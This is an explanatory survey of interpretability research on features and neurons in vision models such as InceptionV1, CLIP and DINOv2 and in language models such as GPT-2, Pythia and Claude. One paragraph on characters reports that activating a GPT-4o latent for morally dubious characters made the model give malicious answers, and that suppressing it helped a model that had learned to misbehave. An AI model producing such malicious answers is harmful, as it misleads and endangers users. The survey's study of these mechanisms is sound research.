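The cutoff for "high enough" can be quite low, such as 0.04 in the results that MIT CSAIL published for a first layer with 96 units. Two masks of 50 pixels each pass if they share four pixels, because they then cover 96 pixels between them and 4/96 is about 0.042. Even so, only 13 of the 96 units passed, and they matched seven concepts. Five units were labelled "veined", three "red", and one "sky", with a score of 0.06. None of the seven concepts is an edge at a particular angle, although edge detectors are one of the two main families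 in the first layer of every vision model that Olah's group examined.

The group found a similar problem in InceptionV1's fifth layer. Units that seemed to the group to detect curves, boundaries or eyes were labelled with objects they correlated with only weakly, often objects that such an early layer was unlikely to recognise. One unit's best label was "cat", but it appeared to detect whiskers pointing left.

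If a cat covers 1,000 pixels and a unit marks 50 of them, all on the whiskers, Network Dissection gives the unit a score of 50/1,000, or 0.05, for "cat". That passes a cutoff of 0.04 even though the unit ignores 95% of the cat. The method might have labelled the unit correctly if its list had included an outline for whiskers, but no list drawn up in advance would have included high-low frequency detectors. An advantage of Network Dissection is that two laboratories running it will get the same labels, which Olah's group couldn't promise. It works well for counting the units that match known concepts in many networks, but poorly for discovering new kinds of features.

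### People, regions and emotions

Whereas InceptionV1 learned to sort pictures into fixed categories, CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match pictures from the internet with their captions. This may require knowing who is in a picture or where it was taken. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues studied the last convolutional layer of the image side in four versions of CLIP. They judged 38 of 50 sampled neurons interpretable. Another nine responded to several things that each made sense, and the remaining three were unclear.

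One neuron in CLIP responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him, and pictures of the word "spider". Neurons for other people, real and fictional, behave similarly. The neuron for Donald Trump also responds, more weakly, to Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. Goh and colleagues hand-labelled about 650 pictures across this neuron's range of activation and estimated that more than 90% of pictures with activations above 30 standard deviations relate to Trump. Most people whom CLIP can recognise have no neuron of their own, so the model represents them with combinations of related neurons.

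Dozens of neurons respond to emotions. The surprise neuron responds to startled faces, even mostly hidden ones, and to the written text "OMG!" Other families of neurons cover religions, holidays, brands, art styles, colours, seasons and fictional universes. A few neurons are typographic, such as one for the ending "-ing", which may help with words that the model can't fully read. CLIP's ability to read text also makes it easy to fool. When the researchers pasted the word "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat, the model gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5%.

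Region neurons respond to place names, flags, buildings, clothing and faces, and many respond to the right part of an unlabelled world map. Their number depends on the definition. In the version that Goh and colleagues studied most, the five words most strongly associated with the neuron were all explicitly geographic for 2.5% of neurons. This count excludes a Canada neuron that responds to "hockey". Including such cases gives about 4%. A broader definition gives up to 8%, because many neurons respond mainly to something else and only weakly to a region, such as an entrepreneurship neuron that responds weakly to California.

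We can infer less about these families from one member than we can about families in early vision. Finding a neuron for Australia gives us little evidence about whether there is one for Britain, and in some versions of CLIP a neuron for Europe covers Britain as well. "Region neurons" is a useful heading, but it allows far fewer predictions than "curve detectors" does.

A neuron can also respond to different kinds of things at different activation strengths. One of the model's three Africa neurons responds most strongly to flags and country names, but at medium strength it responds mostly to people's ethnicity, so its medium activations would be unreliable for finding pictures about African countries. Other neurons reflect troubling associations, such as one that responds both to words about terrorism and to words about Islam.

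Some neurons seem to combine concepts only because their names are spelled alike. One neuron, for example, responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Goh and colleagues suggested that such concepts overlap in one superficial respect and then spread out in different directions. Cammarata later called a similar idea recursive generalization.

### Curve detectors that the neurons had missed

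The ten curve neurons leave gaps at certain angles, where no neuron responds strongly. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the same five layers and tested the latents with the same kind of drawn curves. Some latents closely matched the known neurons, and others filled several of the gaps.

Part of the missing information was in another family of neurons. Olah's group had listed "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two very different angles, and suspected that they helped to cover the gaps. Gorton's dictionary split one of these neurons into a latent for each angle and a third latent for both. When she trained new dictionaries with a larger sparsity penalty, the third latent weakened and the other two grew stronger. This fits her earlier suspicion that the third latent was an error of the method, but it also shows how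 much the list of features depends on the researcher's settings.

The dictionary also helped explain a second-layer neuron that the group hadn't been able to place in any family. The neuron contributes to latents for brightness gradients, colour contrast and complex Gabor filters. In the fifth layer, a neuron for boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary latent and a fur-specific one. Gorton chose these examples to illustrate what dictionaries can do and didn't measure how often they do it.

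The number of curve detectors in InceptionV1 therefore depends on the unit counted. There are ten if the unit is a good neuron, more if it is a latent, and one if the catalogue lists blocks of directions. With any of these units, the network is found to detect curves and distinguish their angles, so there is better evidence for this kind of feature than for any particular count.

### Dictionaries for newer image models

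Newer image models are mostly transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and treat each patch as a token. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 32,000 latents on one of them, Meta's DINOv2, which learned from pictures without labels or captions. They examined which latents matter for three tasks, rather than sorting them by appearance. For each task, they took a linear readout of the model's activations and multiplied each latent's average activation by its weight in the readout.

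For classification, the most important latents included some for objects and their parts. But for several classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the top three was active almost everywhere except on the animal. When the researchers masked the animal, the latent's activation disappeared from the background too. Without this test, the latent could easily pass for a background detector. The researchers call these "Elsewhere" concepts, which mean something like "there is a rabbit in this picture, but not here". Network Dissection would label such a latent poorly, because its overlap with the rabbit's outline is close to zero and the best available label might well be "grass".

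The top 50 latents for segmentation, the task of dividing a picture into objects, all followed outlines or other boundaries. For depth, Fel and colleagues altered pictures to remove one cue at a time, for instance by blurring away shadows, and recorded which of the 100 most important latents changed. They found three groups, one dependent on converging lines of perspective, one on shadows and soft lighting, and one on sudden changes between fine and coarse texture. The last group resembles the high-low frequency detectors. Some latents depended on several cues, and they don't present the three groups as a complete list.

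They found more kinds of features by looking at where latents are active. Besides the patches, DINOv2 has four register tokens, which don't correspond to any part of the image. Hundreds of latents are active only on these tokens, and the ones the researchers inspected respond to properties of the whole image, such as motion blur, lighting or wide-angle lens distortion. Three other latents are active across the entire dataset and indicate whether a patch is at the left, right or bottom of the image. For CLIP, *Beyond Semantics* (2026) likewise proposes sorting latents by the scope of their information as well as by meaning. That seems sensible, since an entry labelled "blur" could refer to a blurred patch or a blurred photograph.

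Dictionaries can also find categories broader than any single object. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) counted how many units in DINOv2 almost perfectly cover a superordinate concept, one that includes several narrower ones, as "animal" includes "dog". None of the model's 61,440 original features did, but 479 of the 491,520 dictionary latents did. Having eight times as many units doesn't explain the difference, because only 6 of 491,520 random directions met the same standard. Still, the 479 latents are only about 0.1% of the total.

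Fel and colleagues doubt that a catalogue of DINOv2's features should be a list of separate directions. Some of their latents form nearly opposite pairs, such as white shirts and black shirts, so two entries describe the ends of one axis. Latents also cluster more than they would if features were nearly perpendicular. The researchers hypothesise that the model places each patch among a few typical examples on several scales at once, such as a rabbit among animals, brown among colours and fluffy among textures. An entry would then be a region around a typical example instead of a direction. But the clustering could also arise because a dictionary trained to minimise reconstruction error puts more latents where the activations vary most.

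## Kinds of features in language models, sorted by what they respond to

The first layers of InceptionV1 detect edges, and detectors for animal heads appear a few layers later. In 2022, researchers proposed a similar progression for language models, based on models they had trained with a modified activation function that made neurons easier to interpret. They thought that early layers join pieces of words into words (detokenization), middle layers represent more abstract ideas, and late layers turn words back into the tokens the model has to output (retokenization). The proposal was preliminary, since they had looked only briefly at most of the neurons. Later work supports much of it, but simple and abstract features occur in the same layers more than it suggests.

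### Tokens and word forms

The simplest features respond to single tokens. In Meta's OPT models, many neurons in the early layers are active if and only if the current token is a particular one or completes a particular short sequence.

Dictionaries contain latents of this type too. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that latents for single tokens are most common in early layers and latents for pairs of tokens in later ones, probably because attention has by then brought in information about the previous token. In layer 8 of GPT-2, which has 12 layers, most latents responded to at least one of 212,000 common sequences of up to six tokens. Not all of these are necessarily sequence detectors, because a latent for cooking, for example, would also respond to some common phrases about cooking. The latents that responded to none of the sequences seemed to have more interesting meanings.

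Some latents combine a word with its grammatical form. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) examines the latents active on "growing" in a one-layer model. The top two both respond to the "-ing" form of "grow". A linguist would probably list "grow" and "-ing" separately, so that each could combine with other entries. A dictionary that gives each combination its own latent needs many more latents, as with the word–role pairs in Zhang and McCoy's sentences.

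### Joining pieces into words

Tokenizers often split words in unhelpful places. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) recounts an example from the 2022 work, in which the tokenizer split "Libertarian" into "Libert" and "arian" and some neurons responded to the whole word. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) calls the words a model assembles this way an inner lexicon. The comparison to a lexicon is loose, since several vectors can combine to form one word and the model may retrieve the same word in more than one layer.

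Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, worked out how the assembly happens. They took about 8,900 English words that Llama 2 7B normally receives as single tokens and split them into pieces. Near the end of the model, they compared the stream at the last piece with the stream for the intact word. When the two were most similar, the model's top prediction for the next token was the same 78% of the time, compared with 24% when they were least similar. The model still recognizes "advanced" when it is split into "ad" and "vanced", but when it is split into "advance" and "d", the model predicts "raft" or "iet" next, as if the "d" had started a new word.

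They then compared successful splits with failed ones. "Po-or" succeeds and "err-or" fails, although both end in the same piece, so the difference must come from the first piece. When they copied the second layer's attention output at the last piece from "po-or" into "err-or", the result moved 53% of the way towards the representation of "poor". Copying it between ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat" had only about an eighth of the effect. For splits that share their first piece, copying the attention output did almost nothing, but copying the MLP output closed 53% of the gap. So attention brings in a weak signal about the first piece, and the MLP combines that signal with the last piece.

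The same two steps occurred in all twelve models tested. The steps took one to five layers in models that encode relative positions by rotating vectors, and five to ten in models that learn a separate vector for each position. The evidence is weaker for rare names and technical terms, because they are always split into pieces and there is no intact version to compare them with.

### How neurons share phrases

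A model also has to recognise pairs of words that mean something different together, such as "social security". In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for the neurons involved using sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier to detect a property of the text from the activations of at most k neurons. Setting k = 1 finds the most informative neuron, and larger values of k test whether several neurons do better together. They tested more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

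For 21 compound terms, many neurons in early layers could distinguish the term from its separate words almost perfectly. But on a wider range of text, each of these neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three neurons solved this problem for "social security". Suppose "social security" activates each of the three at 2, while each unrelated phrase activates only one of them, at 3, and which one varies from phrase to phrase. Then no single neuron reliably separates "social security" from the unrelated phrases, but the sum is 6 for "social security" and 3 for each of the others.

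Features for phrases such as "social security" are some of the best evidence for superposition among the neurons of a real language model, and they count against Linsefors's expectation that MLP neurons have little of it. Superposition works well for phrases because only one phrase can end at any given token, so the features rarely interfere. Gurnee and colleagues inferred from the weights that the first quarter of the MLP layers uses much more superposition than the rest. A neuron catalogue of those layers would therefore list "social security" under several neurons, none of which is a good entry for it.

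Some latents respond to much longer fixed phrases. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a dictionary that learns how long each latent tends to stay active. The most persistent latents stay active while a passage stays on one subject, while short-lived ones respond to particular strings, syntax or templates. In its example, one short-lived latent responds to the word "License" in a standard sentence found in many source files, although its description, "legal terms and conditions related to software licenses", suggests that it responds to a subject. A latent for the subject of licensing should stay active through the rest of the licence, so persistence is an easy way to check such descriptions.

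Late layers have the reverse task of producing words piece by piece. For example, one neuron activates on "n" and promotes "app", which helps the model write "nappies" as three tokens. This neuron makes little sense as a detector of the letter "n", so it is better catalogued by its effect on the output.

### The same token in different contexts

In the 2022 models, three early neurons responded to "die", one in German text, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans. None responded to the English verb. Other neurons distinguished the "<" of HTML from the "<" of Python. Such neurons form a family that varies by token and context, much as the curve detectors form a family that varies by angle.

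An especially large number of latents respond to the word "the". Bricken and colleagues found one for "the" in mathematical prose, and *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists 15 from a single layer of another model. Dictionaries probably contain so many because "the" is very common, and a dictionary trained to reconstruct activations can reduce its total error a lot by reconstructing common tokens precisely. As with the apostrophe latents, it is unclear whether a catalogue should have 15 entries or one entry with 15 variants.

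Position is another kind of context. Some OPT neurons respond to a range of positions in the text regardless of the words there, and the counting latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku measure the distance from the last line break.

### Grammar

Around 2019, researchers trained classifiers on BERT's activations and recovered parts of speech, sentence structure and the nouns that pronouns refer to. Simpler properties, such as parts of speech, tended to be readable from earlier layers. The classifiers could use a whole layer at once, so they showed that grammatical information was present but not which units carried it.

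*Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) reports that a small group of dictionary latents is enough to identify each part of speech. The groups are larger for open classes such as nouns, which keep gaining new members, than for closed classes such as pronouns. But the latents partly track particular words, positions in the sentence and the conventions used to label the text. For example, a classifier could recognise determiners by combining latents for "the", "a" and "this", even if the model had no latent for determiners in general.

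The words a single neuron responds to can match a grammatical category closely but not exactly. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in layer 8 of Pythia 6.9B that responds to every passive verb in their test data, but also to neighbouring prepositions and some participles that modify nouns. A neuron in the next layer responds to most verbs, especially infinitives, but not to passive ones. "Passive verb" and "verb" would be reasonable first labels for these neurons, but the first is too narrow and the second too broad.

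### Kinds of text

The clearest single-neuron features in language models may be those that respond to a particular kind of text. A neuron in a one-layer model from 2022 responds to Base64, a way of writing data as long strings of letters and digits. It makes tokens found in random-looking mixed-case strings more likely and common English words less likely. Because the model has only one layer, the neuron affects the output only through these direct changes to token probabilities.

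Gurnee and colleagues call such units context neurons, and found examples for French, code in the programming language Go, and US patents. The keyword "return" exists in many programming languages, but the Go neuron responds to it only in Go. Most of these neurons are in the middle layers. Ablating one made predictions much worse in its own context and changed them little elsewhere. The loss on French text rose by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest, which has about 40 times as many neurons.

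Even these neurons don't match their categories exactly. The French neuron also responds to French names in English text, and many code neurons stop activating inside comments. A neuron for the titles of scientific papers did very well on the test data, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations in a larger sample. Most of the others were on section headings, which were rare in the test data.

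### People and places

When the same researchers probed for athletes, they found neurons for players of particular sports. The average activation on each token showed that these neurons respond to almost anything about the sport, including players' names. The hockey neuron was actually a Canada neuron, but testing it only on lists of athletes would have made the label "hockey players" seem correct.

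A model may also have no unit for a category that people find natural. Some Pythia neurons respond according to a person's gender and others according to whether the person is alive. A model could represent a living female footballer by combining these with a football neuron. A classifier for that category would then do badly with one neuron but well with three. Superposition produces the same pattern of scores, so researchers can't tell the two apart from the scores alone.

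The evidence is better for features that respond to places. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with a form of transcoder that covers all the layers and has 30 million latents. Given a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin", and latents for Texas are active while it computes the answer. When the researchers suppressed these latents and activated ones for California instead, the answer changed to "Sacramento". Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas ones but barely changed a group that promotes capitals in general.

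The best-known named-entity latent is one for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It responds to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, so a list of words can't fully describe what it responds to. It responds to the photographs even though the researchers trained the dictionary only on text.

### Ideas shared between languages

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Some of the latents involved were specific to one language and others were shared. Of 27 latents in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 were influential enough to appear in the researchers' diagrams for all three, so a shared latent may matter more in one language than in another.

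They tested this account by changing one part of the task at a time:

- **The operation.** In the middle layers, they replaced the latents for opposites with latents for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used.
- **The word.** On the token for "small", they replaced early latents for size with latents for heat, again from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot", in the right language each time.
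- **The language.** In the first few layers, they replaced the latents that track the language of the text. The model gave the same answer in the new language.

These experiments are much stronger evidence than a list of multilingual examples, because latents found in English had the predicted effect in French and Chinese. However, the first experiment required unnaturally high activations. The researchers set the synonym latents to six times their normal activation, and the answer changed only once the multiple reached about four.

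To see how general the sharing is, they recorded which latents were active anywhere in a paragraph and anywhere in its translation, then measured the overlap by intersection over union, the score that Network Dissection uses for pixels. Translations overlapped most in the middle layers and much less near the input and output. The overlap was higher than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese, which don't share an alphabet. Names and numbers that stay the same in translation could account for some of the overlap, but they don't explain why it peaks in the middle.

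English is still the default for expressing these shared ideas. The shared latents for "large" often have stronger direct connections to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages. Those languages depend more on additional latents that select the right word.

### What makes a feature abstract

Researchers often label latents "abstract" or "semantic" on much weaker evidence than this. In *fmxcoders* (2026), GPT-4o-mini scores each latent separately for meaning and for surface form, based on the tokens that most strongly activate it and a little surrounding text. A latent counts as semantic if its meaning score is above 0.7 and its surface-form score is below 0.3. The instructions give US states and cities as an example of a perfect meaning score. A latent that responded to a memorised list of state names would pass, even if it didn't respond to any description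 of a state that left out the name.

A better test is whether a latent responds to the same idea in texts that share no telling words. One latent in Claude 3.5 Haiku is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, as in 36 + 59. It is also active in an astronomical table, at a point where a measurement began at minute 6 and should last about 39 minutes, and in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model can work out the year by adding 36 to 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the latent with one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Nothing in the citation mentions addition, so the latent must track the sum. However, the researchers chose these cases because they had worked out well, and they say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

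Latents for reasoning have done much worse. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested latents that were much more active on worked solutions to problems than on ordinary web text, with 100 latents for each of 22 combinations of model, layer and data. When they inserted a few of the tokens that a latent responded to most strongly into ordinary text, 45–90% of the latents became noticeably more active. These latents were therefore responding at least partly to words such as "wait".

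For 248 of the remaining latents, Gemini 3 Pro tried to refute the idea that the latent tracked reasoning. It wrote texts that activated the latent but contained no reasoning, and reworded real reasoning until the latent barely activated. It succeeded for all 248. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of textbook problems. The test is severe because Gemini could make up to ten attempts per latent. Running it on latents with well-established meanings, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, would show whether any latent can pass.

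Ma and colleagues also explain why a dictionary might favour the cue word over the reasoning. Suppose that an activation is

h = a v + b g

where v is the direction of a cue such as "wait", and g is everything that varies between one piece of reasoning and another, spread evenly over n other perpendicular directions. A dictionary has these same directions and a sparsity penalty λ. The penalty shrinks every coefficient by λ/2 and sets those below λ/2 to zero. With a = b = 1 and λ = 0.5, the cue's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.75. If n is 144, a typical coefficient of g is only about 1/√144, or 0.08. Almost all of these fall below the cutoff of 0.25, and at most 0.3% of the variation in g survives on average. With 16 directions, the limit would be 48%. So a sparse dictionary can keep the cue and discard the reasoning even if the network represents both.

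There is some evidence that this happens in practice. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) averaged the activations of Qwen3.5-9B-Base over passages of 32 to 512 tokens and trained a dictionary on the averages. The paper then looked for backtracking, where a writer abandons one approach and tries another, in texts with cues such as "wait" removed. The new dictionary detected 66% of the cases, compared with less than 5% for two dictionaries trained on individual tokens. The information was already in the network's activations, so a catalogue based on token-level latents would have missed a feature that the network has.

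### Emotions, characters and the model itself

In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026), Guo, Wu and Yiu sorted latents to compare language models with the human brain. One latent in layer 24 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers responds to "terrified of the dark", and they classify it under emotion. Another in the same layer responds to "she believed that he", and they classify it under social and mental content.

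The word "terrified" could activate a latent for the word itself, for the idea of fear, or for the emotional state of someone in the text. Negation would help to separate these. "She was not at all afraid of the dark" mentions fear but describes someone who isn't afraid. A latent that responds equally to this sentence and to one about a frightened person might still track the idea of fear, but its catalogue entry should be "fear as a topic" instead of "someone is afraid".

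Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, report internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wanted to explain why language models sometimes appear to have emotional reactions. Anthropic's summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), suggests that training is the cause. Developers train a model to act like a character with human-like traits, so it may develop internal machinery that imitates parts of human psychology. Labelling a representation "fear" describes what it is about and leaves open whether the model feels anything. Stanford's Luo Lab considers it debatable whether such computations can teach us about emotions in biological brains.

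Language models also seem to have features for types of character. In 2025, OpenAI researchers found a latent in GPT-4o that responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Artificially activating it made the model give malicious answers, and suppressing it in a model that had learned to misbehave improved that model's answers. The latent therefore has a similar meaning whether the model is reading about such a character or acting as one.

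There is less evidence for features that respond to a model's own situation. Lindsey and colleagues describe signs of simple circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku that track how much the model knows and affect whether it answers a question or declines. These circuits respond to something like "a name the model recognises", which depends on the model's training as much as on the text. The model doesn't need a general representation of itself to respond to this property.

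### How well the order by layer holds up

Several later studies fit the 2022 picture. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and concluded that models work in four stages, beginning with detokenization. Ma and colleagues measured how much of a latent's total activation falls on the 30 tokens that activate it most. In Gemma 3 4B, this share was lowest in the middle layers and higher towards the first and last layers. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, translations of the same text also share the most latents in the middle layers.

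*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) reports that even the first layer contains hundreds of neurons that respond to high-level properties of the surrounding text. The method approximates some of the attention output as a simple summary of that text, and finds the neurons using the weights and a single calibration text. This finding is plausible because recognising French, for example, takes little more than noticing many French words nearby, and one round of attention can collect them.

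Late-layer features can also be classified differently depending on whether one sorts them by what they respond to or by how they affect the output. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes the latents specific to English in one model. In the first few layers, they mostly respond to punctuation, word parts and short phrases. In the middle layers, they respond to longer phrases and idioms, and in layer 15 to style, dialogue and the structure of lists. The layer 15 latents respond to the most abstract properties, but they could still help choose the next token, because the right next word often depends on whether the text is formal or conversational.

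### How common each kind is

Few researchers have counted how many latents of each kind appear in a random sample, and their counts depend heavily on how they define the kinds. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4 label every latent in selected layers of GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B as semantic, syntactic, lexical, predictive or other. They used about 6,700 semantic latents, which would be about 41% of one of their GPT-2 XL dictionaries. Two graduate students checked 500 latents per layer and changed 11% of the semantic labels. The "predictive" group doesn't really belong in a sorting by input, because it contains latents whose activation tracks the uncertainty of the model's next-token prediction.

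Wang and colleagues used a stricter definition. They sampled 1,000 latents from each dictionary and, for each latent, took ten passages that strongly activated it, all from different documents. A latent counted as high-level if at least six passages shared a concept or function that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. In a standard dictionary, 17.2% of the latents passed, compared with 34.8% in one trained on averaged passages.

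The gap between 41% and 17.2% is therefore weak evidence of a difference between the two models. A latent for the word "dog" could count as semantic for Guo and colleagues but would fail the stricter test. Wang and colleagues also included rarely active latents in the total, which lowers the percentage. The doubling within their own study is more informative, because the two dictionaries had the same size, model and training text. It means that abstract features seem scarce in large part because dictionaries are trained one token at a time.

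## Kinds of features in language models, sorted by what they do

GPT-2 has neurons that make year numbers such as "1970" more likely as the next token, and others that make them less likely. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) found that even the neurons that make years less likely are active far more often when the next token really is a year. Both groups seem to respond to places where a year is plausible, so a catalogue sorted by input would give them the same entry despite their opposite effects.

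Other units have an effect but aren't tied to a particular topic. For example, a neuron that lowers the model's confidence in its next prediction can be active on text about anything, so a list of that text wouldn't explain much about what the neuron does.

### Neurons that recur across training runs

Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know which neurons reappear when researchers train the same model again from different random weights, because they expected recurring neurons to be easier to interpret. They took five copies of GPT-2 medium and recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one copy, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others. Some correlation would appear even if single neurons had no special status, so they also mixed each layer's neurons with a random rotation and searched again:

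excess correlation = average over the other copies of (best match − best match after rotation)

A neuron scores 0.6 if its best matches average 0.8 before rotation and 0.2 after. The researchers called a neuron universal if it scored above 0.5, a cutoff they admit is arbitrary. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%, compared with about 4% in GPT-2 small.

The universal neurons were usually inactive and occasionally very active, as expected of neurons with a single meaning. Many had near duplicates in the same model, including 105 neurons for the marker that opens a text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that zeroing universal neurons changes predictions more than zeroing other neurons, and that most neurons that are universal at one point in training remain universal later.

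The five copies share few matching neurons but have nearly the same mix of functions at each depth, so a function can recur much more reliably than the neurons that carry it out.

### Raising, lowering and splitting token scores

Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output vector w by U, the matrix that produces the token scores. Instead of looking only at the tokens a neuron promotes most, they examined the shape of the whole list of effects and found three common patterns:

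- **Prediction neurons** raise a small set of related tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and barely affect the others.
- **Suppression neurons** lower a small set, such as tokens that contain an opening bracket.
- **Partition neurons** divide the vocabulary in two. One raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't, which roughly settles whether the next token starts a new word.

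Two statistics identify the first two patterns automatically. Kurtosis is high when a few values lie far from the rest, and the sign of the skew shows which side they are on. Suppose a neuron raises 10 of 1,000 tokens by 1 and does not change the others. Its effects have a kurtosis of about 98, compared with 3 for a bell curve, and a skew of about +9.8. If the neuron lowers the same ten tokens instead, the kurtosis stays the same and the skew becomes −9.8. A neuron that raises half the vocabulary by 1 and lowers the other half by 1 has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of only 1, but its variance is about a hundred times that of the other two neurons.

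In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons become steadily more common after the middle of the network, and then suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them in the last layers. Five Pythia models show much the same pattern. Pythia uses separate matrices to read tokens in and to score them at the end, so the pattern probably doesn't come from GPT-2's use of one matrix for both.

The model raises the score for years and then lowers it again. To explain this, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that many neurons each make a slightly wrong estimate of whether a year comes next, and that the sum is better calibrated than any one of them. The suppression neurons' activity before real years fits this idea. A more direct test would be to remove these neurons and see whether the model becomes overconfident about years.

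These labels are most reliable near the end of the network, because U multiplied by w leaves out what later layers do with a neuron's output.

### Changing the model's confidence

One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium has almost no effect on any token's score, and there are no later layers for it to influence. Yet its weights are among the largest in the model. Training penalises large weights, so they would probably have shrunk if the neuron did nothing useful.

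The neuron works through the rescaling step just before the scores. Leaving out some constants, the model computes

scores = U (x − mean(x)) / sd(x)

where x is the final stream vector and sd(x) its standard deviation. The neuron adds a long vector in a direction that U almost ignores. This increases sd(x), so every score shrinks. Suppose the part of x that U reads has length 5, and the neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 12. The total length is now 13, and all scores fall to 5/13 of what they were. If the vocabulary had two tokens with scores 2.6 apart, they would now be 1.0 apart, and the favourite's probability would fall from 93% to 73%. It would still be the favourite. Gurnee and colleagues call this an entropy neuron, because entropy measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are.

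Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, tested the mechanism in GPT-2 small. They set a neuron to its average activation and measured how much the loss changed, which gave its total effect. Then they did the same while holding sd(x) at its original value, which gave its direct effect. The share that passes through the rescaling is

1 − direct effect / total effect

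If the total effect is 0.010 and the direct effect is 0.002, the share is 80%. The two effects hardly differed for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed a lot for six entropy neurons. For some of those six, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. About a dozen of the 768 dimensions in this model's stream have almost no influence on the scores, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those dimensions. Similar neurons exist in several other model families, including in LLaMA2 7B.

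They also found neurons that change confidence in another way. When a model is unsure, its predictions move closer to each token's frequency in the training text. Token frequency neurons adjust each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of that frequency. To identify them, the researchers ablated a neuron while keeping the scores fixed along this frequency direction, and measured how much of the neuron's effect disappeared. One such neuron in Pythia 410M lowers confidence by making common tokens *less* likely. This works because the model tends to predict common tokens even more often than their frequency justifies, so making them less likely brings its predictions closer to the true frequencies.

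Forcing a neuron to a high value shows what it can do, but not whether the model uses it that way. Stolfo and colleagues therefore studied a case where confidence changes naturally. They gave GPT-2 small the same 100-token passage twice in a row, so that the model could largely copy the repeat. During the repeat, they capped one entropy neuron at its average value from the first passage. The entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%, so the neuron normally lowers the model's confidence. On ordinary text, the neuron makes correct predictions slightly worse but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

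### Switching attention heads on and off

Each attention head spreads attention weights that sum to 1 over the current and earlier tokens. Heads often put nearly all of this weight on the marker at the start of the text, which carries no information about what follows. In GPT-2 medium, the vector that a typical head copies from this marker is about 19 times shorter than those it copies from other tokens. A head that gives the marker 90% of its attention has only 10% left for other tokens, so its output is small.

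A neuron in an earlier layer can bring this about by changing what the head looks for. Gurnee and colleagues score each pair of neuron and head by

(W_Q w) · k

where w is the neuron's output vector, scaled to length 1, W_Q is the matrix the head uses to form its query, and k is the marker's key, the vector that the query is matched against. A positive score predicts that the neuron turns the head down, and a negative score that it turns the head up. To check the prediction, they deleted the neuron's contribution from the input to that one head and left it in place everywhere else. For a neuron in layer 4 and a head in layer 5, deleting positive activations reduced attention to the marker and made the head's output longer. They show only a few such pairs, which is enough to establish the function but not how much of the model's attention these neurons control.

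### Erasing or strengthening earlier results

Since every layer adds to the same stream, a neuron can also change what earlier layers have written. The quickest indication is the angle between the vector r with which it reads the stream and the vector w that it writes:

cos(r, w) = (r · w) / (‖r‖ ‖w‖)

Suppose r has length 1 and an earlier layer has written 2 along r, so the neuron's activation is 2. If w = −0.5r, the cosine is −1 and the neuron adds −1 along r, halving the earlier result. If w = 0.5r, the cosine is +1 and the neuron raises the result to 3. The "New York" neuron from the toy example reads along (2, 2, 0) and writes (0, 0, 1.5), so its cosine is 0 and it adds something new without changing what it read.

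In the GPT-2 models and Pythia-160M, almost all neurons that are active very often have strongly negative cosines. Most of these neurons are in the first quarter of the layers, and few are universal. Their cosines rarely fall below about −0.8, an angle of roughly 143 degrees, so even the most extreme neurons write something besides the reverse of what they read.

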